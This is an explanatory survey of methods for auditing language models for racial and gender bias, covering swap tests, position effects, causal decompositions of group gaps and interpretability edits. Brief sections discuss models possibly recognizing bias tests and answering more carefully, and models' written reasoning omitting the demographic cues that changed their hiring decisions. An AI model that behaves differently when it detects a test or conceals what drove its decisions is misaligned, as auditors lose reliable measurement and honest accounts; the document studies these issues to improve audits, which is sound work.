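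This evidence against the reversal is weaker than it looks. The 0.067 margin came from Lukk's result for Asian claimants, but the enlarged test compared Black and White applicants. Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants either. Vohra and Ravikiran also let the models give tied ranks, and acknowledge that forcing a strict order might have produced part of the original reversal. Marcuzzi and colleagues found a much larger effect of this kind when they made models choose between two people. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's requests on their five models, the estimates went in the same directions as Lukk's but were too imprecise to confirm either effect.

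### Position in the list

When Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank four different applications, being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the rankings. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, but an auditor who always listed the White applicant first could easily mistake a position effect for racial bias.

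Longer lists can produce larger position effects. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could pick the résumé that matched a job. A small model did well when that résumé came first, but much worse when it came fifteenth. One variant of the paper's own method did well when the matching résumé came first, largely because the first résumé was always labeled "A". Auditors should therefore rotate the labels as well as the positions.

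Position effects can also hide bias. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes conflicting audits of a decision model called Jev. One audit found that swapping pronouns changed its decisions. Another found no demographic effect and attributed this to a bonus for the first option and a "don't know" option that received many of the answers. In a third study, removing that option replaced the abstentions with confident, stereotyped choices.

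### Do models recognize the test?

A model that recognizes a bias test might answer more carefully than it would in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the earlier requests and asked what the requests were for. One version of the question had the models choose from a list of purposes, and the other let them answer in their own words. The table shows how often the models identified a ranking request as a test of fairness or bias.

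| What differed between the four applicants | From a list | In their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Only names signaling different races | 100% | 89% |
| Only a hobby or neighborhood, apart from similar names | 100% | 89% |
| Qualifications, and names signaling different races | 70% | 2% |
| Qualifications, with names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The prompts in the last row serve as a placebo because they contained no demographic comparison. The models still called 74% of them fairness tests when that answer was on the list, so the list must have suggested it. When the models answered in their own words, they almost never described a disguised test as a test. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about using a model's internal activity to detect whether it recognizes a test, because the detectors mostly responded to the standard layout of benchmark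 questions.

The hobby condition also helps explain the ties. Lukk suggested that models split money equally because they had recognized a test of race or gender bias, and noted that they rarely did so when claimants had different reasons for needing help. But unlike a name, a reason for needing help is relevant to the decision. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the models gave tied ranks every time the applicants differed only in race, or only in a hobby or neighborhood. The models may treat equal applications equally. Since they also called both kinds of prompt fairness tests, the experiment cannot show whether they tied for that reason or because they recognized a test. Either way, a transparent ranking test that always ends in a tie shows little about how a model ranks applicants who really differ.

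### Faults in the test materials

When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions for rating job applicants, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower under one version. But the study's schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 points under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of the new wording fell to 0.01 points.

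Templates cause subtler problems. Their wording can change the result, as *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) also found, and they can exaggerate how differently a model represents texts about different groups. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that the separation between these representations fell by about half or more when natural paraphrases replaced the templates.

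In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) inserted racial labels into template sentences and had models classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Many models wrongly classified sentences about White people as negative more often than the average across groups, and wrongly classified them as positive less often. This happened with three sets of templates, both in models trained for the task and in models that were only given instructions.

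The suspected cause is markedness, the habit of stating a characteristic only when it differs from an assumed default. American writers often mention that a president is Black, but seldom write "White president". The phrase is therefore rare in training text, and a model may react to its rarity rather than to the race. Labels for heterosexual people and men, which writers also tend to leave out, produced similar patterns.

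This explanation is plausible, but Kohankhaki and colleagues have not tested it directly, which would require training a model on text that labels every group consistently. The models they tested are also old. Among those they trained for the task, the largest gap between groups in wrongly negative classifications averaged 0.207 for Llama 2 13B but only 0.020 for Llama 3 8B. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest also testing an unlabeled version, such as "a CEO" alongside "a White CEO" and "a Black CEO". If adding either label lowers the score, the model may be reacting to labels in general. However, the model may assume that an unlabeled CEO is White, so the unlabeled version is not a neutral baseline.

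A model that judges the answers can add its own errors. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added typos and informal spelling to texts that four judge models then checked for bias. In all 25 conditions, the changes caused the judges to report bias in neutral texts more often than to miss real bias. If one group's texts contain more informal spelling, a judge could therefore report a group difference that comes from the spelling.

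### A checklist for swap tests

- Run baseline edits that match the swap in size and, if possible, in kind. Compare both the amount of change and its direction.
- Include a negative control that should have no effect and a positive control of known size. The positive control should be about as small as the bias that would matter in practice.
- Use the product's own format and at least one other. Rotate positions and labels, and check that each group received equally strong applications.
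- Choose the main comparison before collecting data, and correct the other results for the number of tests.
- Report the smallest detectable effect. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, it is about 2.8 times the standard error. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring ratings, the standard error was 0.023 points, so they could reliably detect a difference of about 0.064.

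## Splitting a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts

A gap between groups can come partly from differences in education, work history or age, which a swap test does not change. To work out how much each contributes, an auditor needs a model of what causes what.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes how each variable gets its value. Suppose an auditor studies a screener for an accounting job using three variables: an applicant's sex, years of experience and score. In the model's graph, arrows run from causes to effects, here from sex to experience, from sex to score, and from experience to score. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that one variable does not directly affect the other.

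Each variable that has causes in the model also has a mechanism, which is an equation for its value:

experience = 4 + 2 × man + u

score = 10 × experience + 3 × man

"Man" is 1 for men and 0 for women. The letter u stands for unobserved causes of experience that vary from person to person, such as luck or family duties. In this invented model, men have two extra years of experience because earlier employers preferred them. The screener adds three points for being a man and shortlists anyone who scores at least 60.

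An intervention replaces one variable's mechanism with a fixed value and leaves the other mechanisms alone. Suppose the screener rejected a woman with five years of experience, who scored 50. To find out what would have happened had she been a man, the auditor takes three steps:

1. Use the facts about her to work out her unobserved causes. Since 5 = 4 + 0 + u, her u is 1.
2. Set "man" to 1.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. Her experience becomes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 years, and her score becomes 73.

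Under this model, she would have made the shortlist. But a swap test puts a man's name on a résumé that still lists five years of experience, so the score rises only to 53 and the screener rejects her again.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this kind of comparison into a standard. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if:

P(Ŷ had A been a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ had A been a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

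A is the protected attribute and X is everything else recorded about the person. The part after the bar describes the actual person and is the same on both sides. The equation must hold for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. Changing the attribute to a′ leaves the person's unobserved causes the same, but it can change schooling, experience and anything else the attribute affects.

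The standard applies to individuals because, as Kusner and colleagues point out, strong discrimination against some people and in favor of others can cancel out in an average.

The simplest way to meet the standard is to use only information that the protected attribute does not affect. In the accounting example, the screener could score people on u. It would then ignore the men's two extra years of experience, even if those years made them better accountants.

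A prediction can also fail a swap test and still be counterfactually fair. In one of the paper's examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges extra for red cars and ignores race will overcharge people of that race. Suppose that redness = race + aggression, where race is 0 or 1. The insurer can recover aggression by subtracting race from redness, and charge $100 × (redness − race). Changing only the recorded race from 0 to 1 lowers the price by $100. But if the driver's actual race had been 1 instead of 0, the car would have been one unit redder and the price would have been the same.

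Kusner and colleagues applied the standard to survey data from 21,790 American law students. Their ordinary model predicted first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and admission test scores. One fair version used an estimate of each student's underlying knowledge, and another used the parts of the earlier grades and test scores that race and sex did not predict. The typical error of the fair versions was 5% to 6% higher. According to the causal model, the ordinary predictions were unfair by race, and leaving out race and sex did not fully fix this. The predictions were close to fair by sex, because sex was only weakly linked to the scores in the fitted model. These results show how the method behaves if the causal model is right, which the researchers assumed.

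### Choosing which paths are unfair

Many people would object to a screener that adds points for being a man but accept one that rewards experience. An auditor can separate these two influences by measuring path-specific effects, which involves changing the attribute along some paths in the graph and keeping its original value along the others.

Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, are the standard example. In 1973, the university admitted 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. Within departments, however, admission rates did not differ significantly by sex. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, analyze the case with a graph in which sex may affect admission directly or through the choice of department. If nothing else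 affects both that choice and admission, the direct effect is:

sum over departments of (share of women who applied there) × (men's admission rate there − women's admission rate there)

This estimates what would have happened if the women had applied to the same departments but written "male" on the form. It is a swap test that uses records instead of an experiment. Bhadane and colleagues point out that the sum can be zero when one department favors men and another favors women, so an auditor should also report each department separately.

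Most writers on the case treat the direct path as unfair and the path through departments as fair, but the data cannot show whether either path is fair. An admissions committee may not be to blame if stereotypes steer women away from some subjects. But a university that offers few places in the subjects women choose may be partly responsible for the part of the gap that runs through departments.

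In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) present software that has a language model write profiles of invented people and lets the user decide which effects to remove. In one example, the user removes the direct effect of sex on salary but permits effects that run through education. In an experiment with invented population data, permitting those effects left a larger salary gap than removing all effects did, and someone who saw only that gap could not tell that the user had chosen to keep it.

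### Dividing the whole gap

A direct and an indirect effect do not always add up to the group gap, because confounders contribute too. Plečko uses a decomposition that includes all three parts. Let x₀ and x₁ be the two groups, Y the outcome and W the mediators. Y(x₁, W(x₀)) is the outcome for someone whom the last mechanism treats as a member of x₁, but whose mediators are what they would be in x₀. Y(x₁) is the outcome when both correspond to x₁. With E for the average, and with signs chosen so that the parts add up:

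direct = E[Y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀] − E[Y(x₀) | x₀]

indirect = E[Y(x₁) | x₀] − E[Y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀]

spurious = E[Y(x₁) | x₁] − E[Y(x₁) | x₀]

The middle terms cancel when the three lines are added, which leaves the observed gap between the groups.

In this invented example, x₀ stands for White applicants and x₁ for Black applicants. A screener shortlists 40% of inexperienced White applicants from the north. Experience at a large firm adds 30 percentage points, coming from the south subtracts 10, and being Black subtracts 5. In both regions, 60% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants have this experience, and race caused the difference. The south accounts for 20% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants.

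| Applicants | Shortlist rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants as they are | 56% | |
| The same people, if the screener treated them as Black | 51% | Direct: −5 |
| The same people, if they also had the work histories they would have had as Black people | 45% | Indirect: −6 |
| Black applicants as they are | 42% | Spurious: −3 |

The 14-point gap is therefore made up of 5 direct points, 6 indirect and 3 spurious. Starting from the Black applicants would give the same split, because every factor here has the same effect on everyone. If experience helped White applicants more than Black applicants, the direct and indirect parts would depend on which group the auditor started from.

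### What the auditor has to assume

The two middle rows describe people nobody has observed. Plečko estimates such rows from records with this formula, where z stands for the confounders and w for the mediators:

sum over z and w of P(y | group A, z, w) × P(w | group B, z) × P(z | group C)

Each factor can come from a different group. For the second row, the auditor takes shortlist rates from Black applicants, and work histories and regions from White applicants.

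The formula gives the right answer only under certain assumptions. To separate the spurious part from the rest, the recorded confounders must include every common cause of group membership and the outcome or mediators, and group membership must not affect the confounders. To separate direct from indirect effects, there must also be no hidden cause of both the mediators and the outcome, such as a talent that gets people hired by large firms and impresses the screener. The records must also include people with every combination of characteristics that the formula uses. If no Black applicant from the north had worked at a large firm, the auditor would have to guess that group's shortlist rate.

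*Identifiability of Causal-based Fairness Notions* (2022) collects rules for using a causal graph to check whether the data can determine an effect. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) built FairMind, a prototype that automates this kind of causal analysis for a dataset. But an auditor who gives it the wrong graph will still get the wrong decomposition.

### Replacing the world's mechanisms with a model's

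A screener usually takes a person's education and income as given and predicts one outcome. A language model writing a story about someone may invent the education, income and outcome, and these may not match the real population. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten sources of US population statistics, covering subjects such as health, jobs and crime, and found that they did poorly overall.

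Plečko's method therefore starts with a survey of real people and replaces its mechanisms with those of a language model, one at a time. The study covered ten open-weight models and three US surveys from 2023, with 8,192 people sampled from each. For marijuana use, the confounders were age and sex, and the mediators were education and income. The table shows the real effects for all three surveys, in percentage points with 95% margins of error. A positive number means the outcome was more common in the group named second.

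| Outcome and groups | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly marijuana use, White and minority adults | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.0 |
| Diabetes, White and minority adults | 5.7 ± 2.0 | 2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 |
| Income below $50,000, employed men and women | 10.4 ± 1.9 | 0.3 ± 1.3 | 0.5 ± 2.7 |

"Minority" here means African American or Hispanic. Combining the two could hide differences between them.

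In the marijuana test, the prompt first gave a real person's race, age, sex, education and income, and the language model wrote a short story that added whether the person used marijuana. This stage replaced only the real mechanism for the outcome with the model's. Next, the prompt gave only race, age and sex, so the model also invented education and income. In the last stage, the model invented race, age and sex as well.

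Llama 3.3 70B, another language model, then extracted the invented facts from each story. A person checked its records for 140 stories. About 5% of these stories were too vague to judge, and Llama's records matched the person's judgment on 96.4% of the rest. Plečko recalculated the three effects after every stage.

### Gemma and marijuana

In the real data, the effects on marijuana use add up to −1.8 (−3.8 + 0.2 + 1.8). Minority adults were slightly less likely to report monthly use than White adults, even though they were younger on average and younger people use more. The results for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, were quite different.

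| What Gemma supplied | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the survey) | −3.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| Marijuana use | −1.8 | −1.1 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Education, income and marijuana use | 4.3 | −0.4 | 6.7 | 10.6 |
| Everything | −1.0 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

In stories where Gemma generated people's education, income and marijuana use, minority people were 10.6 percentage points more likely to use marijuana. The direct effect was 4.3 ± 2.9 points and the spurious effect was 6.7 ± 3.2 points, so both differ significantly from zero. Plečko concludes that Gemma has a stereotyped belief that minorities use more marijuana, even after accounting for education and income.

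The other rows make that conclusion less secure. When Gemma was given people's real education and income, its direct effect was −1.8 ± 2.7, which is compatible with no effect or a small one in either direction. When it generated everything, none of the three effects was significant, and the margin for the direct effect was more than eight points. The study also calculated 270 model effects (ten models, three surveys, three stages and three kinds of effect). If every true effect were zero, 13 or 14 would still be expected to look significant by chance.

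The middle stage is also hard to interpret. Gemma generates education, income and marijuana use in one story, so the drug use could influence the income, whereas the graph assumes that income influences drug use. Plečko acknowledges that the method does not cover models that reason from effects back to causes.

An auditor who cares about decisions on real people should give the most weight to the first stage, since a real decision usually starts from known facts. The direct effect at that stage is a swap effect, meaning the average effect of changing the stated race while keeping the other facts fixed. The auditor could estimate it more precisely by submitting each profile twice, once with each race.

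### Amplified, dampened and reversed effects

Plečko compared each of a model's 27 effects with the matching real one. A model amplified an effect if its own effect had the same sign and was larger, dampened it if it had the same sign and was smaller, and reversed it if the sign changed. Individual models amplified 15% to 44% of the effects, dampened 30% to 59% and reversed 7% to 44%. On average, the ten models amplified a third of the effects, dampened just under half and reversed a fifth.

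These labels don't account for the margins of error. Three of the nine real effects are indistinguishable from zero: the indirect effect on marijuana use, and the indirect and spurious effects on income. Their true signs are unknown, so some of the "reversals" may be noise. The labels also don't include one for a model that roughly matches reality.

Models from the same company were no more similar to each other than chance would predict. The most similar pair, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, came from different developers. With only ten models, the test could have missed a moderate similarity within companies, but an auditor should not assume that a result for one model also holds for others from the same company.

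### Qwen and diabetes

The real gap in the diabetes survey data is 3.2 points. Minority adults had a higher risk both directly and through differences in education, income, weight and exercise, but their younger average age offset much of this added risk. When Qwen 3.5 27B received all of these facts and supplied only the diagnosis, the direct effect fell from 5.7 points to about zero. The indirect effect was 3.2 points, close to the real effect of 2.7 points.

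In medicine, a model in which race has no direct effect could underestimate the risk for minority patients who match White patients on weight, income and exercise. This does not settle whether the model should use race to estimate that risk, because race may only stand in for unrecorded causes such as diet or access to doctors.

When Qwen invented everything, the direct effect became −1.8 ± 1.6, the indirect effect −6.3 ± 1.5 and the spurious effect −1.6 ± 3.3. Minority people in its stories were 9.7 points less likely to have diabetes. The indirect reversal is much too large to be chance, while the direct one is only just significant. Most of the indirect reversal came in two steps. The indirect effect fell to −0.1 once Qwen invented people's education, income, weight and exercise, and to −6.3 once it also invented their race, age and sex. A hospital that gives the model real patient records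 would not encounter that last change, but a company using Qwen to generate artificial patients might.

### When the only evidence is text

Plečko's surveys have a separate column for each variable. An auditor studying past moderation decisions, or how people respond to each other online, may have only the text and the outcome, with no way to rerun the decision.

Feder and colleagues use the example of a forum where posts with a female icon get fewer likes to show that text can play several causal roles. If the auditor wants to measure the effect of the icon, the topic of a post is a confounder. If the auditor instead wants to measure the effect of being a woman, and gender influences what people write about, topic is a mediator. And if a post mentions "my pregnancy", readers can infer the writer's gender from those words, so they are part of the treatment. Holding the text fixed removes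 confounding but may also remove the effect the auditor wants to measure.

To estimate the effect of the icon, the auditor can match posts by topic. Suppose each icon appears on 100 posts. Posts about parenting get 10 likes with a male icon and 9 with a female one, and posts about games get 20 and 19. If 80 of the female-icon posts and 20 of the male-icon posts are about parenting, the female-icon posts average 11 likes and the male-icon posts average 18. Comparing posts on the same topic reduces the difference from 7 likes to 1.

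In practice, software has to extract the topic. Feder and colleagues describe methods that group posts by the words they share, and others that train a language model to find the features that predict both icon and likes. Any confounder the software misses, such as a writer's experience on the forum, still biases the estimate. But if the software captures so much that the extracted features reveal almost exactly which icon a writer chose, no male-icon post will match a typical female-icon one.

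Text can also be a mediator between a person's group and someone else's response. *Text as Causal Mediators* (2021) considers whether US Supreme Court justices interrupt female advocates more often because of their gender or because of how they speak. The design treats separate aspects of an advocate's language as mediators. If a researcher does not measure one of them, such as hesitation, its effect is included in the apparent direct effect of gender, so that effect cannot be interpreted as the justices' bias.

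Rewriting can supply the missing comparison. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) proposes having a language model transform posts, for example to change how angry they are, and then predicting the response to both versions. This works only if the rewrite changes nothing else that affects the response and the predictions are accurate for rewritten posts. Random assignment does not solve the first problem. Fong and Grimmer show in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* that researchers who randomly assign whole texts to readers still cannot isolate the effect of one feature, such as an attack on a candidate, because texts with that feature may differ in other ways too. An auditor who can still run the system should edit texts directly and check the edits, because that requires fewer assumptions.

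### Disagreement about the graph

Experts can agree on the data and still disagree about the arrows in the causal graph. In the accounting example, region was a confounder. A historian might object that housing discrimination determined where many Black families could live, so race affected region. Region would then be a mediator, and its 3 points would move from the spurious part to the indirect part. The same records would give a split of 5 points direct, 9 indirect and 0 spurious.

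Missing variables can matter more. If the auditor had no data on work history, the 6 points attributed to it would be counted as direct, raising the direct part from 5 to 11. Plečko's income analysis may have this problem. Its mediators are education, working hours and type of employer, but not occupation. If women more often work in lower-paid occupations, the "direct" effect of 10.4 points includes that difference, so it does not measure unequal pay for the same job.

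A hidden cause of both the mediator and the outcome can make the direct effect look larger or smaller than it is. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection to the Berkeley analysis. Suppose applicants with strong mathematical training choose certain departments and are also more likely to get in. Men and women within one department may then differ in training, so their admission rates could be equal even if the department treats them unequally.

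Bhadane and colleagues developed a test that allows for such hidden causes. If sex has no direct effect, then for every department, the share of all women who apply there and get in, plus the share of all men who apply there and get rejected, cannot exceed 100%. The same holds with the sexes reversed. Under their graph, a larger sum would prove a direct effect. But the sum can exceed 100% only if the share of women who apply to the department and the share of men who do average more than half. With 101 departments, the test has little chance of detecting discrimination. Bhadane and colleagues also prove that any data that pass are compatible with no direct effect, so a better calculation on the same records could not remove this weakness.

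Kusner and colleagues accept that some assumptions behind counterfactuals can't be tested, even by experimenting on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. They recommend treating a causal model as provisional and stating its assumptions so that others can challenge them. An auditor who simply compares applicants with the same work history is also making a causal choice, but may not state it.

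When experts disagree about the graph, the auditor can repeat the analysis with each plausible version. In the accounting example, the direct effect is 5 points whether region is a confounder or a mediator, so the two sides could agree on it. Kusner and colleagues cite a method for making predictions approximately fair under several competing causal models at once. Okanović and colleagues let a language model propose the graph but warn that experts may have to correct it. They leave the effect of uncertainty about the graph to future work.

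Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose a professional certificate that is missing from the records raises an applicant's chance of being shortlisted by 10 percentage points. Among applicants with the same region and work history, 40% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants have it. The certificate then accounts for 10 × 0.20 = 2 points of the 5-point direct effect. To account for all 5, the difference between the groups' rates would have to be 50 percentage points instead of 20. Someone who knows the profession can judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

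Bhadane and colleagues cite more general methods, but each covers only some kinds of hidden cause. A 2020 method by Kilbertus and others assumes particular forms for the equations, and a 2024 method by Schröder and others addresses hidden causes that involve the protected attribute. Neither covers the general version of Kruskal's objection, in which the hidden cause affects department choice and admission but has no link to sex.

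## Finding which internal parts of the model carry the effect

A swap test shows that changing a name changes the output, but not how the model produces that change. An auditor who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can investigate this with correlational or causal methods. The auditor can record how the values the model computes while processing a prompt vary with the group, which is correlational, or change those values and check whether the output changes, which is causal.

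A language model processes text in a series of layers. For every token, each layer calculates a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Researchers often call one position in this list a neuron. Each layer also has attention heads, which move information between tokens, for example from "nurse" to a later "she".

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something, such as an applicant's sex, from the model's activations. Suppose a screener's last layer holds two numbers for each applicant. The first is 1 for men and 0 for women, and the second is years of experience. If the score is 10 times the second number, the first number has no effect on the score. If the score also includes 3 times the first number, men get three extra points. A probe would identify every applicant's sex in both cases, so its success shows only that the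 information is present. Changing the first number would change the score only in the second case.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues criticize probes for this reason and add that it is hard to separate what a probe has learned from what the model has learned.

### Following an effect through one neuron

Vig and colleagues borrowed causal mediation analysis from statistics and applied it to the parts of a network, mainly in versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model. One of their prompts is "The nurse said that". They measure bias as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", and proceed in four steps:

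1. Run the prompt as it is. "He" gets 3.1% and "she" gets 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14.
2. Replace "nurse" with "man", run the prompt again and record the activations. The ratio is now 31.5 / 2.4 = 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.
3. Put "nurse" back, but set one neuron to the value it had with "man". The change from the original ratio is the indirect effect, which runs through that neuron.
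4. Use "man" again, but hold the neuron at the value it had with "nurse". The change is the direct effect, which bypasses the neuron.

With y for the ratio, the last two steps are:

indirect effect = y("nurse", neuron as with "man") / y("nurse") − 1

direct effect = y("man", neuron as with "nurse") / y("nurse") − 1

A mediator in a language model is part of a program, unlike education or income. The auditor can set it to any value and rerun the same sentence, so they don't need to assume that there are no hidden causes.

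The total effect reflects grammar as well as bias. A model that assigned "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" would have a ratio of 1, but replacing "nurse" with "man" could still raise the ratio to 13.1, because "he" is the right pronoun for a man. Some of the neurons this method finds may therefore carry ordinary grammar.

In another experiment, Vig and colleagues changed "she" to "he" in sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared the probabilities of "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them. Most of the other heads contributed little, and many reduced the effect. The influential heads were mainly in the middle layers, whereas the most influential neurons in the first experiment were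 in the word embeddings and the first layer. The apparent location of the bias can therefore depend on the task and on the kind of component the auditor tests.

### Testing many components

Researchers also call step 3 activation patching, and *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) treats it and causal mediation analysis as the same technique. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the quantity it estimates with Pearl's "do":

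indirect effect = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

Here m is a measure of the output, such as the log-odds of a "yes", and x is the original prompt. The component's activation is a on the original prompt and a′ on the edited one.

Patching every component separately would take too long, so Marks and colleagues describe a shortcut called attribution patching:

estimated effect = slope of m with respect to a × (a′ − a)

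If the log-odds rise by 0.5 for each unit of a neuron's activation, and the edit raises the activation from 1 to 3, the estimated effect is 1. This shortcut assumes the slope stays the same between the two activations. It underestimated effects in some early parts of the model the researchers studied, so they averaged slopes at ten points instead.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) applied both a probe and patching to 1,034 pairs of prompts that made the same request in language associated with women or with men. The probe could detect the difference from the first layer and performed best at the fifth of 28. Patching these early layers also changed the output most, so the two methods identified the same part of the model. The study measured the change in output with KL divergence, which does not show whether either style got better answers.

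### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

An auditor can also try to remove a concept from the activations. The usual method is to average the activations for texts about each of two groups, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length 1, which gives a direction u. The projection v · u measures how far an activation vector v lies along u.

Ablation sets this projection to zero. Affine editing sets it to b, the midpoint between the two groups:

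v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Suppose the average projection is 12 for résumés with White names and 8 for those with Black names. Ablation sets both to 0, which may be far from any value the model normally computes, while affine editing sets both to 10. The drop in the swap effect after the edit estimates how much of that effect depended on this direction.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this on hiring decisions. They changed the names on 111 real résumés from information technology workers and told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the racial gaps in four open-weight models were no more than about 2 percentage points. They then added Meta's name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page to the prompts. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points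 to 11 in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The bias was similar in size when they deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's description.

For the internal edit, Karvonen and Marks calculated directions for race and gender from a separate set of invented scenarios. They used these directions to apply affine editing to every token in every layer of the four open models. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the models lost between 0.1 points (Mistral) and 3.7 points (Gemma 3 12B).

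They also removed the candidates' names and listed membership in a college's alumni group instead. The models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The same edit greatly reduced this gap, even though its directions came from scenarios that did not use colleges. This suggests names and colleges affect the decision through a shared representation, which a swap test alone could not show. That representation might still include class or anything else both cues signal.

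### Removing features a person can read

To calculate a direction, the auditor has to know which group to look for. Marks and colleagues developed a way to discover unwanted signals by inspection, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as language associated with women.

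They tested it on the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues had collected. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could learn gender instead of profession and still label every training example correctly. They found 67 features that influenced the classifier, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession and set those to zero. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession, so if a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match the person's gender about 50% of the time.

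| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct profession in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed instead | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing neurons worked less well than removing features, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose the neurons. The improvement from removing features is good evidence that the classifier had relied on gender. But the underlying model, Pythia-70M, is tiny, and the autoencoders failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variation in its activations, so inspecting the features would miss any signals in the remainder.

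### Before and after instruction tuning

Internal measurements can also help trace a bias to a stage of training. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, had 29 models choose between pairs of résumés that stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status. Instruction-tuned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Across ten matched pairs of models, these effects were much smaller before instruction tuning.

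Before instruction tuning, the models hardly responded to qualifications either, so many of their choices may have been close to random, which could explain part of the increase. Tuning increased the weight on each qualification by 235% to 352%, compared with 396% for being female, 413% for being Black and 152% for being disabled.

The researchers then changed one label at a time in Olmo 3 32B and measured how far the resulting change in activations pointed toward selecting that candidate. In early layers, tuning had made almost no difference. By the last layer, it had shifted the contribution of race by +0.440, gender by +0.267 and disability by −0.083. The researchers changed only the labels, not the activations, so a difference in a middle layer might not affect the answer. They also found that the safety portion of Olmo's tuning data mentioned disability less often than race or gender,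 and advocated equality for disabled people less often. Showing that this caused the penalty would require retraining the model on different data.

### What models write about their reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit factors that influenced the decision. Karvonen and Marks searched it for references to race or gender in conditions where the decisions were biased and found none. In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet favored Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points, and its decision on 63 résumés changed with the demographic cue. Its reasoning never mentioned the cue in those cases. Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, but the overall gap was statistically significant.

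*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested five small models on BBQ, the question-answering benchmark. Another model judged whether each piece of reasoning was biased. The correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was below 0.6 for all 11 kinds of bias. However, the researchers counted every wrong answer as biased, so ordinary mistakes could have weakened the correlation.

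They also inserted reasoning into the prompts. Biased reasoning made the answers worse, and unbiased reasoning generally made them better. Written reasoning can therefore influence an answer, but an auditor cannot assume it includes every influence. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searches for factors that significantly change hiring, loan or admissions decisions but do not appear in the written reasoning.

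### When an internal edit misleads

An edit can push activations into states that never occur in normal use. Karvonen and Marks used the midpoint because ablating the race and gender directions left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) deleted a 500-dimensional "race subspace" from Gemma 2B's activations in a hiring task. The model then rejected everyone, a failure that is easier to miss than invalid answers because it brought the bias score to zero. Deleting a random subspace of the same size had the same effect. An auditor should therefore report selection rates after an edit and include a random edit as a baseline.

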